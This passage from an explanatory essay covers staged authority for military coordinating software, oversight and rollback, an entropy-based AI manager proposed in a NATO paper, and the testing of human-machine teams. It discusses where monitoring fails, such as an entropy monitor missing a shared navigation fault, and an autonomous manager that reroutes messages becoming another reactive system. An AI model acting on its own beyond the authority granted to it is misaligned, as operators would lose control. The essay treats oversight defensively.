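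Nodes can also agree on limits that stop them from overreacting. If the three command posts each corrected only a third of the shortage, together they would fix it in one update. But if two posts then lost contact, the remaining one would still be 1.8 aircraft short on average after two updates, when without the limit it could have fixed the shortage immediately. The posts could instead agree that only one of them may correct shortages in each area, which works well unless the network splits and nobody knows which post is in charge. Separate height bands for different types of uncrewed aircraft are simpler and would prevent the clash between their lost-link rules, but would give the aircraft less freedom to manoeuvre.

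### Giving the software authority in stages

A navy could first run the coordinating software in the background, where staff could compare its plans with their own without acting on the software's. The software could then make recommendations, later assign tasks that are easy to reverse, such as radar searches, and eventually move ships. The navy might require 300 missions without a failure before one step, to show that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 before another, to show that it is below about 0.1%.

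Running the software in the background can't reveal feedback, because nobody acts on its plans. The three command posts would each produce a sensible order to send four aircraft, and problems would start only when all three orders took effect. At the recommendation stage, the staff will have rejected some bad plans, so a record of safe missions would overstate how safe the software is alone. Testers need to count the rejected plans as well as the missions that went wrong.

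Monitoring would have to continue after each step. The most useful records would include near misses, tasks that crews refused and cases in which two nodes held different tracks for one object. These are more common than accidents, so a change in their frequency could give an early warning. Someone also needs the authority to move the software back to an earlier stage, and crews need to stay practised enough to take over its work.

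### An AI manager that watches the whole network

A person can't follow every message in a large network, but software might detect when the pattern of messages changes. *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, a paper by Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe for a NATO research meeting, proposes software that would monitor communications, sensors, positions and people's heart rates. It would find the source of unusual coordination and suggest a remedy. For example, if an enemy jammed the link between a crewed aircraft and its uncrewed partners, the software might recommend another network with enough capacity for the mission.

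The method turns each source of data into a simple label every second, such as "channel on" or "channel off". Together, the labels describe the state of the whole system. The software then looks at the last 60 seconds and calculates the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of that time the system spent in state i. H is 0 if the system stayed in one state throughout, and 2 if it divided the time equally among four states. A sharp rise in H means that people and machines have stopped repeating a routine and are reorganising. The software measures how long the rise takes to begin, peak and subside.

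Cooke and colleagues tested the measurements with eight people acting out a scripted space mission. The script included an astronaut drifting loose from the International Space Station, an asteroid strike on a lunar colony and a robot that nobody could trust. Communications settled into a new pattern sooner in a run where the participants dealt with the problems promptly than in one where they deliberately delayed. The busiest radio channels were not always the most informative about the state of the whole system, so a manager that watched only those could miss important changes.

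The experiment shows that the measurements can distinguish two rehearsed performances, but it does not show that they can help manage a battle. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that scripted runs produce too little data for machine learning and that serious failures are rare in real systems too. They also found that engineers have to work out how to turn the measurements into useful advice separately for each use. The part that would recommend remedies, perhaps through a language model, was planned but not yet built.

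Rising entropy also indicates change, which isn't always dangerous. A crew responding well to a missile attack will reorganise quickly, while ten aircraft following the same false position may show no rise in entropy. A manager relying on entropy would probably notice the command posts sending aircraft back and forth, but it could miss a shared navigation fault. False alarms could also be frequent, since a threshold that normal activity crosses 1% of the time would flag about 36 seconds in every hour.

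The manager would need its own assurance case, and it would lose much of its data when ships kept radio silence. If it could reroute messages by itself, it would become one more automated system reacting to the others. At first, it would be safer to have it only send warnings to a person who can check them.

### Testing the people as part of the network

Testing the crew and the software separately can't show how well they will work together. The National Academies committee stresses that a team's performance isn't the sum of its members' individual performances. Members need to know one another's roles well enough to anticipate one another's needs. The committee also found that nobody had developed a computational model of human-AI teams, so engineers had to test the team itself because they couldn't calculate its performance from separate tests.

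Crews from different ships and aircraft therefore need to train together on the software version they will use. The Gettysburg's crew had little of this training with its group before the ship shot down the F/A-18. Some tests should bring together watch teams that have never met, because real operations often do. These tests should also include the staff who direct the network from ashore, whose assumptions about a ship may be out of date.

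Testers can also measure trust by observing what crews do, although DOT&E says surveys are often the only way to assess operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Testers could give a crew 90 good tasks and 10 flawed ones without saying which are which. A crew that accepts all 100 may report great confidence in the software, but a crew that accepts 85 of the good tasks and only one of the flawed ones is a much better safeguard. Repeating the test after several months would show whether the crew had started to check less carefully, and the engineers could update the assurance case with the new figure.

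Handovers need the same kind of testing. For example, a navy would need 59 successful handovers in a row to be 95% confident that watch teams can take over from failed software within 30 seconds at least 95% of the time. The failures should come without warning, including late in a quiet night watch, because crews who expect a test will pay closer attention than usual. The navy would have to repeat the tests as watch teams change and after major software updates.
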